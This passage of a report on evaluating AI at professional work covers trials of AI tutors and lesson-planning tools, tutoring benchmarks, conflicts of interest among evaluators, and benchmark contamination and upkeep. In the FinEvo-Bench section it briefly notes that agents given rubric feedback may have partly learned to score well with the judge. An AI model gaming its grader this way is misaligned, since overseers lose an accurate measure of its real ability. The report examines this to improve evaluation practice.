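The students didn't choose whether to use AI, so the trial is good evidence of the tools' effect. Its timings also include reading and correcting the AI's output, while Vincent AI's average of 35 seconds in the Vals study covers only the time it took to produce an answer.

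The trial can't show how good either tool's unedited work is. A firm that wants an agent to send routine contracts without review needs to test the agent alone, with a strict limit on serious errors. If a firm wants to give its associates an assistant, it needs a trial with associates, because experienced lawyers may catch mistakes that students miss and may also have less to gain from the tool.

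## Evaluations of teaching work

Nobody can tell from a tutor's explanation how much a pupil will remember next month, so graders usually judge teaching by something they can see sooner, such as a lesson plan or the wording of a reply.

Suppose a pupil adds the numerators and denominators of 3/4 and 1/8 and gets 4/12. One tutor explains clearly that the answer is 7/8. Another asks whether 4/12 is more or less than 3/4. A grader with an answer key would prefer the first reply because the second contains no answer. Many teachers would prefer the second, since a pupil who notices that the total is smaller than one of its parts may work out what went wrong. But a pupil who has never met common denominators might get stuck. The best way to find out which reply worked would be to test the pupil without help the following week.

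Experiments differ on how harmful it is to give students answers early. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams without it. A version that gave only tutoring-style guidance avoided this harm.

Fischer, Rau and Rilke tested 334 university students preparing for an exam. Those with an AI tutor scored 0.23 standard deviations (SD) higher than those with only a textbook, a gain that would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 59th percentile. Students with unrestricted access also scored 0.21 SD higher than those who had to read on their own first. This study limited when students could start using the tutor, while the other study limited what the tutor would say.

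### Planning lessons

*ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial in England that tested whether ChatGPT could save teachers time. The trial followed 259 science teachers in 68 secondary schools for ten weeks. Half of the schools, chosen at random, used ChatGPT with an online guide, and the rest avoided generative AI.

The Education Endowment Foundation, which helped commission a trial of ChatGPT for lesson planning, reports that the tool cut planning time by 31%. TeachingTimes' *ChatGPT In Lesson Preparation* gives the saving as 25.3 minutes a week, which implies about 82 minutes of planning without ChatGPT and 56 with it. Education Business reported when the trial began that an independent panel of teachers would compare the quality of the lesson plans. Tes' *EEF* (2024) reports that saving time did not reduce quality.

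The time saving is now mainly of historical interest because models have improved so much since 2024. The trial also can't show whether pupils learn from the lessons, and that limitation still applies. It was designed to measure teachers' workload, and a panel can't judge pupils' learning by reading a lesson plan.

A more recent randomised trial suggests that this matters. When teachers received an AI assistant, their pupils felt less motivated to learn, according to FutureEd's *From the Field*. Pupils whose teachers had been weaker before the trial also scored lower on standardised final exams. *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) reports that pupils found the lessons less interesting, enjoyable and important.

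Alp Sungu, who led the trial, suggests that teachers may be using AI as a crutch. If so, a panel could approve the plans and still miss the problem, because a teacher who hasn't thought through a plan may find it harder to adjust when students are confused.

### Marking and feedback

RAND's comparison of automated judges also tests marking, because it included school essays. GPT-4.1's average error on these was 13.4%, which would be about 2.7 marks on an essay marked out of 20. If grade boundaries are two marks apart, this could easily change the grade, though current models may well do better.

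An average error also combines consistent bias with inconsistent marking. If a model gives every essay two marks too many, a teacher can subtract two from each, but if it marks some essays two too high and others two too low, the teacher has to reread them all.

A pupil can't tell from a mark alone, however accurate, what to do next. Researchers could test a model's written feedback by giving some pupils its comments and others a teacher's, then later setting them all a new essay to write without help. Comparing revised drafts of the same essay would be easier but less informative, because a pupil can copy in a suggested sentence without learning to write better.

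### Testing a tutor's replies

Tutoring has more benchmarks than planning or marking. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) is a static benchmark of multiple-choice questions from teachers' exams. It doesn't test whether a model can think of the options itself and then carry one out with a particular child, as teachers have to.

*TutorCaseBench* (2026) tests both abilities. Its 923 dialogues between a tutor and a pupil are based on published case studies of pupils with learning and behavioural difficulties. In 2,537 items, the model chooses the best response from a list. In another 1,560, it writes its own response, which graders check against a rubric based on the original case. The best of 11 models satisfied a rubric criterion in only 55.8% of the open-ended cases, and models were better at choosing a strategy than at writing a suitable reply. Some of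 this gap may come from the format, because a model can guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question.

Other tests define a good reply in different ways:

- **Resemblance to expert teachers.** *MathTutorBench* (2025) scores replies with a model trained to tell expert teachers from novices. It treats solving a problem and teaching it as separate skills. However, a tutor could learn to sound like an expert without understanding the pupil's mistake.
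- **Teaching principles.** The KMP-Bench test in *From Solver to Tutor* (2026) stops a maths dialogue partway through, asks the model for the next reply and judges it on six principles.
- **Fit to the learner.** *DeepTutor* (2026) introduces a benchmark called TutorBench, which is different from Scale AI's test of the same name. It has three learner profiles for each of 30 collections of course material, and each profile lists what the learner knows well, partly or not at all.

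*TeachBench* (2026) comes closest to measuring learning. An AI tutor teaches a learner from a list of topics and worked examples, and its score is how much the learner improves on a separate test. The tutor never sees the test questions, so it can't pass on the answers.

This is a better thing to measure than the quality of single replies, but the result depends heavily on the learner. A model playing a pupil may have already learned the material in training, and unlike a real pupil, it doesn't get bored or forget things between lessons.

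### A trial in Sierra Leone

Four trials published in 2026 measured how real pupils and students did when they had AI tutors or other AI learning tools, and the results were mixed.

The most positive evaluation is Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), which covers 1,763 pupils in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned half of the maths classrooms to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in two of their four weekly lessons. The trial ran for eight weeks, and all the teachers received the same training beforehand.

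Teachers planned each lesson and wrote the first prompts. Pupils then worked in pairs on one device, with one typing and the other taking notes, and the class discussed what they had learned. Classes that used Gemini gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the other classes, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Oxford MeasurEd, an outside company, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing who had used Gemini.

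Pupils with stronger earlier maths skills benefited much more, with the effect rising by about 0.2 standard deviations (SD) for each SD of earlier skill. If a pupil of average skill gained 0.26 SD, one who started 1 SD below average would gain about 0.06 SD, and one who started 1 SD above average would gain about 0.45 SD.

The trial is good evidence that these lessons worked, but it can't isolate the effect of Gemini. Pupils in the Gemini classes also worked in pairs on prepared questions, which might have helped even if they had used a textbook instead of Gemini.

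### A trial in Tennessee

Oreopoulos and Low ran a much longer trial, over two school years, in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Within each school, they randomly chose which grades would use the practice website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in daily remedial maths sessions. Khanmigo gives students hints and questions instead of answers.

Pupils leave remedial maths when they catch up. If a programme works and researchers drop everyone who leaves, they exclude its successes and underestimate its effect. Oreopoulos and Low therefore kept these pupils in the sample.

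The programme raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, instead emphasises the estimate of 0.14 SD for a full year of active participation. He says Khan Academy had no part in designing or running the trial. The lower estimate is a better guide for a district deciding whether to adopt the programme, and the higher one for a pupil who stays in it all year. At about $15 per pupil per year, the programme could be good value even if the lower estimate is the right one to use.

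Khanmigo itself may have contributed little, because the gains were similar to those from Khan Academy without AI. Nearly all pupils (96%) tried the tutor, but the median pupil messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor open by default, which had no detectable effect on how often pupils wrote to it.

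### Two university trials with opposite results

In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. They randomly assigned half of 30 instructors to add a study assistant, based on GPT-4o and course materials, to their course websites. When they compared sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with the assistant. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower with the assistant, but this difference did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

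Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, doubts that the assistant caused the 0.29 SD drop, because only about 15% of the students who had access ever used it. If only users were affected, they would have to lose about 1.9 SD on average (0.29 / 0.15). That would move a typical student to roughly the bottom 3% of the class, which is very hard to believe.

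The assistant could also have affected students who never used it, for instance if instructors changed how they taught. The result may also be due to chance, because with only 30 instructors, a few strict graders in one group could shift it. The trial is therefore a good reason to test such tools before a university adopts them, but it is weak evidence that using an AI tutor harms learning.

"Tutor" also overstates what most students had, because the assistant answered questions directly by default. Only two instructors had it set to guide students towards the answer at the end of the term. About 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and 0.7% were for feedback on students' own work.

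A larger trial found the opposite. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), instructors designed their own AI tools with technical support. The trial enrolled 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science and mathematics. Some instructors built coaches that asked guiding questions, and others built simulated clients for students to interview. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start using the tools immediately or wait a term, then compared how exam scores changed from earlier years.

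Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.59. Students took the exams under supervision and without AI, so the gain reflects what they could do on their own.

### Why the trials disagree

| Trial | Teachers' role | Use of the AI | Outcome | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google & Fab AI | Planned lessons around it | 69% of pupils reached 12 hours | Outside maths test | +0.26 |
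| Oreopoulos and Low | Supervised practice sessions | Median pupil messaged it in 17% of sessions with a mistake | District maths test | +0.06 to +0.08 |
| Liu and colleagues | Added it to the course site | 15% of students ever used it | Final course grade | −0.37 |
| Li, Bray and colleagues | Designed the tools | Varied widely | Supervised exam | +0.32 |

The two largest gains came where teachers did the most to fit AI into their courses. Those efforts may explain the gains, but the trials also differ in country, subject, student age and software. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, and Oreopoulos and Low note that earlier learning software helped most where it replaced especially weak teaching.

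An experiment that varies only the teaching around the tutor would be more convincing. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, using an online maths exercise. Requiring pupils to get three answers right in a row made more of them do so, but didn't by itself improve their scores on a later test. Combining the requirement with AI help led to the most encouraging later scores, but even those gains were only marginally significant and mostly on material that pupils had practised.

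Low use could explain small effects, though more use doesn't guarantee more learning. In two trials reported in *Access is Not Enough*, nearly half of the elementary pupils given an AI reading platform to use on their own never used it, even though they had set time for it. The rest averaged two to five minutes a week. Oreopoulos and Low cite research in which human tutors got pupils to use a similar platform more without raising their achievement.

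Comparing heavy users with light users can't show whether the tool caused the difference in their scores. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes another study by Jing Liu, who led the Maryland trial. The study followed 6,000 middle-school pupils who had access to an AI maths tutor called Goblins. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. The heavier users may have been more motivated, and might have done just as well without the tutor.

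The choice of outcome matters too, because a course grade can reflect homework, quizzes and participation as well as knowledge. In the Maryland trial, recorded participation in online activities, including quizzes and assignments, fell by 0.90 SD. Where these activities counted towards the grade, students could have lost marks without knowing less. A supervised exam avoids this problem, though it may miss other skills. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that students who had used AI to study a new topic scored 0.27 SD higher on an immediate test taken without AI, and the gain persisted a week later. The quality of their essays hardly changed.

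Students' opinions are a poor substitute for either measure. In the trial by Li, Bray and colleagues, exam scores rose but course evaluations did not, so a university that relied on the evaluations would have concluded that the tools made no difference.

### What ratings of replies can predict

Experts who read a tutor's replies can catch wrong explanations, answers given away too soon and replies that ignore the pupil's actual mistake. There is some evidence that replies they approve of help pupils. SCALE Initiative's *Research Notes* describe a trial by Google and Eedi in which AI drafted messages in online maths chats and a human tutor reviewed them. Oreopoulos and Low report that pupils in these sessions did at least as well as those whose tutors wrote every message themselves. But the website opened a chat whenever a pupil's answer revealed a misconception, so pupils didn't have to decide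 to ask for help.

Rating an AI tutor's replies could not have predicted how rarely pupils in Tennessee would write to it. Suppose pupils write to a tutor in 17% of the sessions in which they make a mistake, and the tutor gives useful help in 60% of the sessions in which they write. Pupils then get useful help in about 10% of the sessions with mistakes. Raising the 60% to 90% by improving the replies would increase this to only 15%. Getting pupils to write in half of the sessions with mistakes would increase it to 30%, even with no improvement in the replies.

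The Sierra Leone trial shows how hard it is to connect good replies with learning, even with both the chats and the test scores. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76.4% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2.1%, a pattern many rubrics would reward, though another Gemini model classified the messages. Pupils shared devices, so Google & Fab AI could not match chats to individual scores. The guiding questions may have caused the gains, but the trial can't confirm it.

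To check whether ratings predict learning, researchers could randomly assign pupils to several tutors and see whether the higher-rated ones produce better results on a later test. This would take a lot of pupils. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, a trial needs roughly:

pupils per group = 16 / d²

Detecting a difference of 0.26 SD requires about 240 pupils per group, but detecting a difference of 0.05 SD between two good tutors requires 6,400. Even more pupils are needed when whole classes use the same tutor, because classmates share a teacher and their results are related. Trials are therefore suitable for testing whether a way of teaching with AI works, but not for ranking every new model.

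### Missing tests

Outside organisations rerun Harvey's legal benchmark as new models appear. Lesson planning and marking appear to have no comparable test in which experienced teachers regularly judge current models' work. Tutoring benchmarks are more common, but most come from research papers in which the benchmark's own developers report the scores.

The trials don't fill this gap, because the models they test quickly become outdated. The Maryland assistant ran on GPT-4o, which was already old when the trial began, and Gemini was updated partway through the trial in Sierra Leone. A school choosing an AI product today can find decent evidence about how to organise lessons around an AI tutor, but very little about which current model plans, marks or tutors best.

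## Who runs the evaluation and who pays for it

A company can influence an evaluation in at least five ways, even though evaluators often call themselves independent. It may write the tasks, pay for the evaluation, hold the answers, run the models or be able to block publication. A company that writes the tasks can choose ones its own product does well, and one that holds the answers can train its model on them.

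A developer that runs its own models can raise its published score by choosing which result to report. Suppose a test has a standard error of two points, and the developer tests five equally good versions of a model and publishes only the best score. If the errors are independent, that score will be about 2.3 points too high on average (1.16 standard errors), even though none of the scores is made up.

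### The FrontierMath dispute

The best-known dispute of this kind involved nearly all of these powers, though it was about mathematics. In November 2024, Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of unpublished problems written by mathematicians. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, far above any earlier model. Around the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians hadn't known this.

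In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, acknowledged that Epoch should have been more open. Its contract had barred it from disclosing OpenAI's funding until around o3's launch. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train on them. No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke this agreement, but outsiders had no way to check.

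Epoch then began creating a holdout set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. The released model was different from the one OpenAI had tested, and the computing budget and the selection of problems probably differed too, so the result doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated, but it does show how much a score can depend on who runs the test. Epoch now publishes the code that defines its FrontierMath runs and plans to make each run fully auditable.

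The table compares FrontierMath at its launch with three professional-task evaluations.

| Test | Source of tasks | Who pays | Who holds the answers | Who runs the models | Who can withhold results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, 2024 | Mathematicians working with Epoch | OpenAI | Epoch and OpenAI | OpenAI, for the o3 score | OpenAI, for the o3 score |
| GDPval | Professionals working with OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, except for public tasks | OpenAI | OpenAI |
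| Remote Labor Index | Freelancers' past projects | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Center for AI Safety; Scale AI runs the grading | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
| Vals legal research study | Law firms | Vals AI | Vals AI | Vals AI | Vals AI, and each seller for its own product |

### AI developers and their suppliers

OpenAI controls every part of GDPval, yet the launch results ranked a competitor's model first, which is good evidence that a developer can run a fair test. But a developer can also stop reporting results at any time. GPT-6 Astra has no published GDPval result, and outsiders can't tell whether that is because its score was disappointing or because OpenAI had better tests by then.

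Mercor, Scale AI and Surge AI sell training data and experts' work to AI developers, so the companies whose models they evaluate may also be their customers. A low score in finance could help them sell finance data, but an embarrassing result could also annoy a customer, so any bias is hard to predict.

Even if the data seller is honest, a developer that buys tasks resembling those in the benchmark may score higher without getting much better at the rest of the profession. Data sellers could help readers judge how likely this is by disclosing which of the developers they test are customers and whether the same experts write both the training tasks and the test.

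### Vals AI's funding and safeguards

Vals AI, which ran the legal studies, sells evaluations. Its chief executive, Krishnan (2026), announced in *Series A* in August that the company had raised $40 million at a $400 million valuation, in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Krishnan also reports that revenue has grown eightfold compared with 2025 and that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have all cited Vals's results.

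Vals's main stated safeguard is keeping its test sets private. *Investing in Vals* (Li, Li et al., 2026) adds that Vals limits the number of runs on them, which makes it harder for a developer to keep trying until it gets a lucky score. Vals has also released some of its testing software, so outsiders can inspect part of its method.

However, these safeguards don't address who pays. According to Sacra's *Vals AI*, Vals AI's customers include AI developers and businesses that use AI. Its public benchmarks mainly build trust and attract those customers. A developer that dislikes its score could take its business elsewhere. Vals AI's *About Vals* calls the company "the independent evaluator of artificial intelligence" but doesn't mention a conflict-of-interest policy. It would help if Vals AI published one, along with the share of its revenue that comes from companies it ranks.

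Vals's business depends on its reputation, which gives it a reason not to favour customers, but the history of credit rating agencies suggests this may not be enough. Li and colleagues, who work for a16z, mean to reassure readers by comparing Vals to two of these agencies, Moody's and S&P. Companies that issue bonds pay the agencies to rate those bonds, and this conflict of interest is a common explanation for the inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, even though the agencies also had reputations to protect.

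### When sellers can stay out

Vals's 2025 study of legal research didn't include the three largest legal research platforms. LegalTech Monitor reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis chose not to take part and gave no reason. vLex agreed to enter Vincent AI but withdrew before publication, saying the study was not designed for enterprise AI tools.

Letting sellers choose whether to take part can bias the results even if the evaluator grades every answer fairly. Suppose five products would score 82%, 78%, 74%, 66% and 60%, and lawyers score 69%. The products average 72%, and two of them do worse than the lawyers. If those two are withdrawn by their sellers, the published average rises to 78%, and every remaining product beats the lawyers.

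Nobody outside the study knows whether this happened, and Vincent AI may have done well. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* gives other reasons sellers stay out. Some sellers complain that their products have changed by the time the results appear, about three months after the test. Large companies also have more to lose, because scoring even one point below a small competitor could look bad. But the delay affects every seller, and a legal research product should be able to handle a test of legal research.

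The published scores are still good evidence about the four products that remained, but much weaker evidence about legal AI in general because, as Artificial Lawyer notes, the missing products are the ones most lawyers use. The February study had a similar weakness because sellers could skip tasks.

A simple remedy would be for sellers to agree to publication before they see their scores, and for the evaluator to name any seller that later withdraws. The problem is smaller with general models, because an evaluator can usually buy access without asking the developer to take part.

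### Non-profits, universities and public bodies

Donors fund non-profit evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. He argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks whether the public would trust a similar arrangement in the oil or tobacco industry.

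These ties are a good reason for disclosure, but they don't show that any particular finding is wrong. The direction of the bias is also unclear. A donor with AI investments might like to see high scores on professional work, and so might a donor who wants to warn the public about AI. The Center for AI Safety, whose purpose is to reduce AI risks, still reported a best score of only 2.5% when it launched the Remote Labor Index.

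Universities and hospitals can often use material that others can't, such as the patient records behind NOHARM and MedHELM. They also have less reason to favour a particular AI company, unless it funds their research or they plan to sell a tool of their own. But academic researchers often publish a test once and move on, so their results can quickly become outdated.

Professional bodies already help set the standard for their human members, so they might seem the most natural evaluators of AI models. The American College of Radiology's ARCH-AI programme recognises facilities that follow its recommended practices for using AI, but it does not assess how well a given model reads a scan. Licensing bodies can also intervene directly, as Utah's medical board did when it urged the state to suspend an AI prescribing pilot.

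Government institutes have public money and no product to sell, but their recent work covers little of what evaluating models on professional tasks needs. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes a US programme in which developers can volunteer models for testing on unseen data. The programme's first three tasks are all image analysis, in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

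Ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the US, the UK and the European Union, have also published joint guidance for outside evaluators. *Best Practice* (2026) recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. But it covers only automated tests that already exist, excludes expert assessment of professional-level work, and leaves most problems specific to testing agents to other guidance.

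### Standards for independence

The most specific standard for outside evaluators is AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, founded and chairs the forum. Under AEF-1, the developer must have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. The standard includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with their results.

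Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out several gaps:

- **Past and future jobs.** The checklist asks whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but not whether they recently left or are discussing a job. In one assessment of Anthropic by the evaluator METR, a member of the team was in job talks with Anthropic, yet the answer on the checklist was "No". By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.
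- **Competitors.** The ban on control covers the developer under test but not its rivals. Goodfire became an assessor for OpenAI in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require disclosure but wouldn't rule out the arrangement for that reason.

Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for the job talks, so readers could learn about them even though the checklist didn't cover them. That is better than secrecy, but it would be easy to add a rule about recent and prospective employment.

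In September 2026, more than 100 people signed stricter conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) requires these evaluators to keep full editorial control, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and have no other significant business with frontier AI companies. A company may ask for redactions only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or privacy.

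Krishnan signed in a personal capacity. The conditions don't strictly apply to Vals when it tests models from outside, but Vals would find it hard to follow the rule against other business while selling evaluation services to the same developers. The ban on payments tied to findings doesn't prevent a company from paying a fixed fee and then declining to hire the evaluator again, so the letter also asks for funding that would continue after an unflattering result.

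### Epoch's reviews of other benchmarks

Standards for evaluators don't show whether a particular benchmark is good. In October 2026, Epoch launched Benchmark Reviews, an auditing project meant to be a consistent source of information about benchmark quality. Its verdict on a benchmark is Verified, Flawed or Not Enough Information.

In an update later that month, Mantell and Stewart reported one benchmark as Verified, three as Flawed, and four as lacking enough information for a verdict. Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate how common flaws are, particularly as Epoch may not have chosen them at random. Even so, outside experts couldn't reach a verdict on half of them, a problem that builders could fix by publishing more about how they made their benchmarks.

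Epoch also builds its own benchmarks, so it is reviewing its competitors' work. The obvious safeguard would be for someone else to review Epoch's benchmarks by the same criteria.

### Combining resources with independence

Developers and vendors have a strong reply, which is that independent bodies often can't afford good tests. GDPval takes roughly 2,000 hours of expert grading per model, which would cost about $200,000 at $100 an hour, excluding the cost of writing the tasks. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, one speaker expects costs to keep rising as models do more impressive work, but thinks people will pay if they care enough about the answers.

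Developers also control access to unreleased models and to information about how they trained them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm and supplement a company's own, "where appropriate". That qualifier leaves companies considerable control over when outsiders can assess their models.

A test can be both well funded and independent if different organisations do different jobs. When outsiders run Harvey's legal benchmark, Harvey can still favour the kind of work its product does well, but it can't quietly drop a bad result. The Remote Labor Index instead splits the work between a non-profit and a data company.

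Another approach is to separate funding from the choice of evaluator. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, because philanthropic support is unpredictable and too small. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators.

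A common fund would make it harder for one company to punish an evaluator for a low score. The companies would still share an interest in good results, so they shouldn't control who gets the money. The Frontier Model Forum, which Tech Policy Press suggests could start the fund, would therefore be a poor choice to run it alone.

Two AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and a science charity, the Simons Foundation, are together committing $15 million in money and resources to pay mathematicians to evaluate AI-produced research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). A similar fund could pay lawyers, doctors or teachers to grade AI work in their fields, as long as the companies don't choose the graders or see the results early enough to block them.

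## Keeping an evaluation current

In July 2026, the best agent completed 15.8% of the projects in Mazeika and colleagues' Remote Labor Index. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) cites Anthropic figures that put Claude Fable 5.2 at 41.3% in November, which would be 99 of the 240 projects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thinks this gain alone shows that the model can do tasks that AI previously could not. Yet more than a week after the model's release, Epoch's description of the index still put scores "in the low single-digit percentages".

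Published scores go out of date fastest, but tasks, answer keys and working conditions age too. A leaked task or a new law can make a score misleading even if nobody changes the test.

### Leaked tasks

Contamination is most likely when tasks are public. Brand and Burnham report that all 480 of the original APEX-Agents tasks were public, compared with 220 of GDPval's 1,320 and ten of the Remote Labor Index's 240. Some of the index's finished projects are also on the web, because freelancers did them for real clients. The evaluators block the pages they know about, but archives and other sites may hold copies.

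Evaluators usually guard against contamination by keeping most tasks private and publishing a few examples. They can then check for it by comparing a model's scores on the two sets. If a model scores around 70% on GDPval, a gap of up to about 7 points between the 220 public tasks and the 1,100 private ones could easily be chance. The Remote Labor Index has only ten public projects, so the gap would have to be more than 20 points to suggest contamination.

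A large gap between scores on public and private tasks could mean only that the public tasks are easier. A wider gap for models trained after the public tasks were released than for older models is better evidence that the newer models saw those tasks in training.

Testing a model can also expose private tasks to its developer. Unless evaluators run the model on their own computers, they have to send the instructions and files to the developer's. *How Good Are GLM5.2, Claude Fable 5, and Others* describes a coding test whose builders avoided this with one model, GLM5.2, by running it on their own cluster. Evaluators can't do that with models whose developers don't release the weights. An automated judge usually needs the rubric, so the judge's developer receives that as well. Evaluators who use models or judges hosted by a developer need a written agreement that the developer won't keep the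 tasks or train on them.

Writing new tasks is the surest remedy for leaks, but the new tasks can't just be old ones with different names and numbers. In *FinEvo-Bench*, Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much agents gain from doing similar work. Their 120 finance tasks include six cases for each of 20 kinds of work, such as calculating insurance payouts. The six cases share a rubric but have different files and conclusions. After each task, the agent received feedback on where it had lost credit and could save notes for later.

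On a 100-point scale, four agents that kept their notes between tasks scored 9 to 19 points higher than copies of themselves whose memory was wiped before every task. The gains were 6 to 9 points larger on the last three cases of each kind than on the first three.

A developer that trained on one version of a professional test might therefore do better on the next, even if none of the new tasks had leaked. Some of this improvement would be real, since analysts also learn from earlier cases. But the feedback came from the same rubric that produced the scores, so the agents may partly have learned how to score well with the judge. New tasks are a better safeguard if different experts write them and they include new kinds of work. Evaluators should also clear an agent's memory between runs.

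### Old sources and changed rules

Over half of GDPval's tasks involve research that relies on live web access, so changes to web pages can make them outdated. When Brand and Burnham tested every link in the 220 public tasks in February 2026, they found dead links in only two tasks. The number of affected tasks could be higher, because a page can still load after its owner has removed the information a task needs. Brand and Burnham expect the number of tasks with dead links to rise.

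Roughly 11 tasks, about 5% of the set, are written from a point in time that is now past, such as the forecast of the energy market in early 2025. Hindsight probably hasn't distorted GDPval's overall score much so far. If it raised a model's success rate on those tasks from 70% to 90%, the overall score would rise by only one point.

Builders can prevent dead links by saving a copy of each source in the task package, although the model then has less searching to do. Hindsight is harder to remove, because even if evaluators block web pages published after a certain date, a model trained later may already know what happened. It is usually simpler to replace a forecasting task once the outcome is known.

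Changes in law and clinical guidance can do more damage because they can make a right answer wrong. This happened in the Vals study of legal research when Colorado's law on hospital forms lapsed. A new drug warning could likewise make a clinical rubric wrong by showing that a treatment the rubric recommends is unsafe.

Rereading every task each month would be very expensive, so builders need a way to find the affected ones:

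1. When experts write a task, they record its date, its jurisdiction, and every statute, case or guideline that the answer depends on.
2. Someone checks those authorities regularly. When one changes, a search of the records finds every task that relies on it.
3. An expert in the field decides whether to correct the answer, add a date to the question or drop the task. A second expert checks the decision.
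4. The evaluators regrade the work they have saved from earlier models and publish the results as a new, dated version with a list of changes.

Adding a date to a question keeps its original answer correct. For example, "Which states required the form on 1 March 2025?" will always have the same answer. But dated questions gradually turn a test of current practice into a test of legal history, so builders should use them sparingly.

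### When to retire a task

Most benchmarks saturate within months, and very good ones may last a year or two, according to the host of Epoch AI's podcast. The range is one to three years according to the page for Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Burnham argues that a test is useful even if models saturate it on release, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number.

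A stricter measure can keep a test useful for longer without new tasks. In February, GPT-5.2 Pro's win-or-tie rate of 74% on GDPval consisted of 60% wins and 14% ties. If win-or-tie rates approach 100%, OpenAI could report wins alone. This would change what the test measures, from how often AI does at least as well as a professional to how often it does better. Brand and Burnham also point out that some tasks may leave little room to improve on the professional's work, so the highest possible win rate could be well below 100%.

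Builders can also choose a kind of task that they can make harder as models improve. Tom Adamczewski, a research engineer at Epoch, took this approach with MirrorCode, in which an AI has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. The programs range from trivial utilities to ones with about 100,000 lines of code, and could in principle be far larger. Even so, models could do many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out.

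A legal equivalent might involve reviewing 8 contracts, then 80, then 800. Builders would need to check that the larger tasks are more difficult, since longer projects on the Remote Labor Index were not harder.

Evaluation builders eventually have to drop some tasks. Epoch removed a basic chart task from its test based on its own work because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart on the first try. Hong and colleagues report that Epoch now partly automates making such charts in its daily work.

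It made sense to stop spending graders' time on the chart, but removing solved tasks lowers the average. Suppose a model scores 100% on the chart and 65% on average on the other 11 tasks. Dropping the chart lowers its overall average from about 68% to 65%, although the model is no worse. If builders replaced every solved task after each round, scores could stay flat for years while AI took over more of the work.

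Builders who remove solved tasks from an evaluation can list them separately and still count them when estimating how much of the job AI can do. An employer may care more about that list than about the score on the remaining tasks. Retesting a few of the solved tasks each year would also show whether a newer model had become worse at them.

If a task has a fault, such as a missing file, evaluators should remove it from every model's results, old and new, and recalculate the scores.

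The rule for retiring solved tasks is best written before anyone sees results, so that nobody can drop a task because a favoured model fails it. The rule also has to require enough attempts. A model that succeeds ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate as low as 74%, since the chance of ten straight successes at that rate is about 5% (0.74¹⁰). A 74% success rate may be good enough for a chart that someone will look over, but not for a prescription.

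After retiring a task, builders can publish it with its answer key. Outsiders can then check the quality of the test without seeing the tasks still in use.

### The interrupted test of Fable 5

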